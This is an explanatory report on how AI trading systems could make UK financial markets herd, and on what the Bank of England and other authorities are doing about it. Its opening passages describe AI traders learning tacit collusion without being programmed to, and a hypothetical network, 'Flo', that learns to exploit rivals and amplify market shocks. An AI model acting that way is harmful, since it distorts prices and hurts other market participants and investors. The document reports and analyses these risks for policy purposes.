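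AI systems could also harm markets in ways other than herding, and Hall, Breeden and the FPC all treated these separately. In herding, each firm acts on its own signal and the harm comes from the firms' combined trades, whereas *collusion* requires each system to take account of the others. If the same traders deal with each other repeatedly, a system may learn, without being programmed to, that it earns more by trading less aggressively as long as its rivals do the same. Hall cited a simulation in which AI traders made profits close to those of a full cartel.

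*Exploitation* means profiting from other firms' weaknesses in a way that triggers or amplifies price moves. Hall's example was "Flo", a neural network that predicts what other traders will do. If Flo predicts more selling, it will sell an asset that is already underpriced and push the price further below the asset's value. In the extreme case, it learns that unstable markets are the most profitable and amplifies any shock. Hall was still concerned about this in November 2026, when he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

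Rules against market abuse already cover manipulation, and a firm's managers can be held to account for what its algorithms do, but a hundred funds that independently sell the same gilts on the same morning break no rule. Herding still makes exploitation easier, because Flo can profit only from selling that it can predict, and it needs less information about each of the other firms' models when those models are alike.

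## Is there evidence that AI makes markets herd, and what is the Bank doing?

AI can make a market herd only if it influences what firms trade, and in the UK it still makes very few trading decisions on its own. In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the authorities cautioned that the comparison is limited because the respondents differed. A group of 105 firms also answered detailed questions about AI agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results.

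Four in five of these firms used agents to help people make decisions. Only 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents that could start and finish a task with little supervision. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms (nine firms at most) used agents for anything as sensitive as executing trades or planned to in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

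These figures count firms regardless of how much they trade, so nine small brokers with little effect on the gilt market would count the same as nine large dealers that might dominate it. Firms can also contribute to herding without using a trading agent. If 40 asset managers used the same model to read a central bank statement and then decided to sell, a survey like this would record 40 cases of decision support.

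Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built, so a firm that buys a model may well not know how similar it is to a rival's.

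Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, compared with 73% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Firms that rent computers from the same company can still run unrelated models, so overlap in the models themselves is a better guide to herding. That overlap is also large. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI, 57% used Google and 35% used Anthropic. These figures don't show how much of this AI is used in trading. In the UK survey, operations and IT had the largest share of AI systems, at about 31%, and no other area had more than 11%.

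### Models that ignore the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009. Traders deal in a single asset that will be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Before learning the signal, the trader has to say what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would follow the majority either way is herding. This definition is narrower than the FPC's, which also covers traders who act alike without copying anyone.

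Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to 32 AI traders and averaged the answers of four models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In one version of the experiment, the price already reflects everything that past trades reveal, so traders never gain by herding. The models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals, and never herded. In 9% of decisions, they traded against the crowd regardless of their signal.

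In another version, the market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news. The price therefore responds too slowly to past trades, and traders can profit by following the crowd. In some runs of this version, Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable.

| Decision | Professionals | AI | AI told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
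| Followed one signal, stayed out on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Traded against the crowd | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Other | 20% | 0% | 5% |

The 6% for the professionals is an estimate, because the 2009 paper did not report herding in this form.

The models avoided the herd largely because they paid it no attention. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. But each earlier trader had a 95% chance of having a signal, and a trader without one buys a third of the time. Each purchase therefore multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by

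(0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05/3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05/3) ≈ 2.26.

Four purchases and one sale bring the odds to about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal divides them by 7/3, but the asset is still worth about 83 on average, so the right decision was to buy at 62 whatever the signal. The price was so low because the market maker thought there was only a 14% chance that any given trader was informed.

Hansen and Lee read their results as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. That may be right for off-the-shelf models, but a trading firm would tune its models for profit. In the experiment, models that were told when to herd earned an average of about 15 lire (the experiment's currency) per decision, compared with 3.8 for those that weren't. Even so, they herded in only 47% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 82%. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that no real firm can tell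 its model when the crowd is right, but a firm that keeps rewarding its model for profit might still teach it to follow the crowd.

A bigger problem with taking comfort from the result is that each trader in the experiment had a separate signal, so traders who relied on their signals made different trades. If 40 asset managers instead got their "private" signals from one model reading one statement, traders who always followed their signals would all buy or all sell. Three of the four models in the second version followed their signal in every decision. The professionals followed theirs about half the time, so they would have disagreed more. Hansen and Lee left the question of shared models to other researchers.

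One of their own variations does show how a shared flaw could affect a market. They replaced the neutral signal colours, white and blue, with red for good news and green for bad, reversing the usual convention. Claude 3.5 then made the wrong trade in every decision, selling on good news and buying on bad. Nova Pro mostly still traded correctly. Llama 3 began to herd, and in one round it bought at 99, when it could gain at most 1, partly because other traders had been buying. If everyone in a market had used Claude 3.5, they would all have made the wrong trade, but with a mixture of models some traders would have been on the other side.

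The experiment has no borrowing, margin calls or shortage of buyers, so it cannot show whether AI would start a spiral of forced sales. Hansen and Lee say they did not set out to model a realistic market. All four models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at learning from other people's trades, which would mean more herding in this experiment.

### Bubbles in simulated markets

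Other researchers have let language models trade with each other and set the price themselves. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the traders knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could work out what the asset was worth. Prices stayed close to that value and bubbles were rare. Hansen and Lee describe a study by Muntoni that also found steadier prices than human traders produce, but that result depended on the models' settings and instructions.

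Bubbles appeared in TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors. Optimistic beliefs spread among the investors and became self-fulfilling, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents. In a second simulation in the survey, similar prompts produced correlated trades, and in a third, the choice of model changed how the market behaved. The last two results fit the FPC's argument about common models fairly well, though neither simulation involved real money.

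One likely reason for the conflict is that the models had different information. A model that can calculate an asset's value can be used without much input from other people's opinions, but real investors can rarely calculate that value and they read a lot of opinions. The Fin-Bias study found that models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in their instructions. So a model might ignore a list of other people's trades, as in the Federal Reserve experiment, and still follow a rating that every other firm's model has also been given.

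*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) used a classic laboratory auction and found that AI traders acted on their stated expectations more directly than people tend to. If so, models that share a forecast would be more likely to place the same order than people who share one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry that agents become more alike in a crisis. It describes agents that share no signal or incentive but still move together, because the protocol that governs them makes them more deferential under stress. An experiment run in calm conditions could miss this effect.

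One way economists look for herding in real trading data is the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure. It compares the share of active investors who bought a given stock with the share who were buying across the market, then subtracts the gap expected by chance. If half of all trades were purchases but 80% of the funds trading one stock bought it, the measure would be 30 percentage points minus the gap expected by chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* covers no studies that had applied the measure to live trading by AI agents.

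### The argument over "wait and see"

In a 2026 report, the Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. In April, Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She gave the FPC's view that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The FPC had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

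Breeden agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was already analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets. These scenarios cover much more than herding, including a possible collapse in AI companies' share prices. In separate work on herding, the Bank and its international counterparts are using simulations to find out when trading agents might act alike and amplify a stress, and whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

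The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, is running a simulation called *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and the researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report but have not yet published findings.

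The Bank may also devote its next system-wide exploratory scenario to AI. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story from October, says AI turmoil is one of several options and the Bank has not decided. The format would suit the problem because, even if a manager doesn't know what a neural network would do in a crisis, the firm could run its model on the scenario and report the trades, then run it again on the prices that all the firms' trades would produce.

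Breeden could fairly dispute the charge that the Bank was merely waiting. But the MPs had asked for a test of firms' readiness, and simulated portfolio managers can't show how real firms' systems would trade in the same crisis.

The committee had also asked HM Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight by the end of 2026. Wraight reports that HM Treasury has since designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the authorities were due to start overseeing them in July. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The regime covers whether a supplier's service keeps running, so it could make an outage less likely or less damaging, but it would not address the risk of a model running normally and giving 40 clients the same bad advice.

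In November the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter. It wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority. The Bank of England also pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Those incidents made the Bank more worried about cyber and operational risk, but they are not evidence that agents herd in markets.

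### Kill switches, trading halts and guardrails

A *kill switch* lets a firm or an authority shut down an AI system at once. The Bank is researching kill switches, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. UK rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. That works well when a single system goes wrong, such as when an agent keeps sending the same order by mistake.

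Switching off AI agents works less well against herding, because each agent may be doing what its firm wants, so the firm has no reason to switch it off. An authority that could see the whole market might have a reason, but switching off many agents at once would remove buyers as well as sellers. If some of those agents were quoting prices for a dealer, other firms could struggle to trade just when they needed to. Switching off an agent also leaves the firm's positions and debts in place, so a leveraged fund would still have to meet its margin calls.

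*Circuit breakers* pause trading after a large price move. They help when prices fall faster than people can react, as in a flash crash, by giving human buyers time to decide whether the lower price is a bargain. Exchanges can pause trading in shares and futures, but gilts mostly trade through dealers, so nobody can halt the whole market as easily. A pause doesn't cancel margin calls, so a fund that can't sell one asset may sell another that is still trading. If agents learn that a halt is coming, they may rush to sell before it starts.

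Requiring a person to approve each trade would keep some of the delay and disagreement that AI agents remove. How much disagreement remains depends on whether the approvers have their own information. If forty managers each have two minutes to check the same model's recommendation, they will probably accept it most of the time.

Some proposals would change the agents' goals. *Dissecting AI Trading* suggests that regulators could put "cognitive guardrails" into agents' instructions, and Breeden has a similar idea of building policy goals into their objectives. For example, an agent's instructions might be to sell more slowly when prices are already falling fast. This comes closest to treating the cause of herding, but a fund that sells slowly may lose money to one that doesn't, so firms would have little reason to adopt such a rule unless everyone had to. A badly designed mandatory rule would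 also give all the agents one more thing in common.

According to Business Quarter, the November report took up Bailey's question of who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions, and noted that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Good records would help settle disputes and let investigators reconstruct a crash, but they wouldn't prevent one, since agents can herd without exceeding their authority. The Bank has also contributed to the FSB's twelve practices for responsible AI adoption, which include testing, model governance and incident management, but firms could follow all of them and still sell at the same time.

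The repo reforms that Benjamin and Breeden support may do more to reduce AI's worst effects than any of these safeguards, although the reforms are not about AI. A minimum haircut on gilt repo would limit forced sales whether the first sellers were people or copies of the same AI model. It would not stop funds that have not borrowed from all choosing to sell at once.
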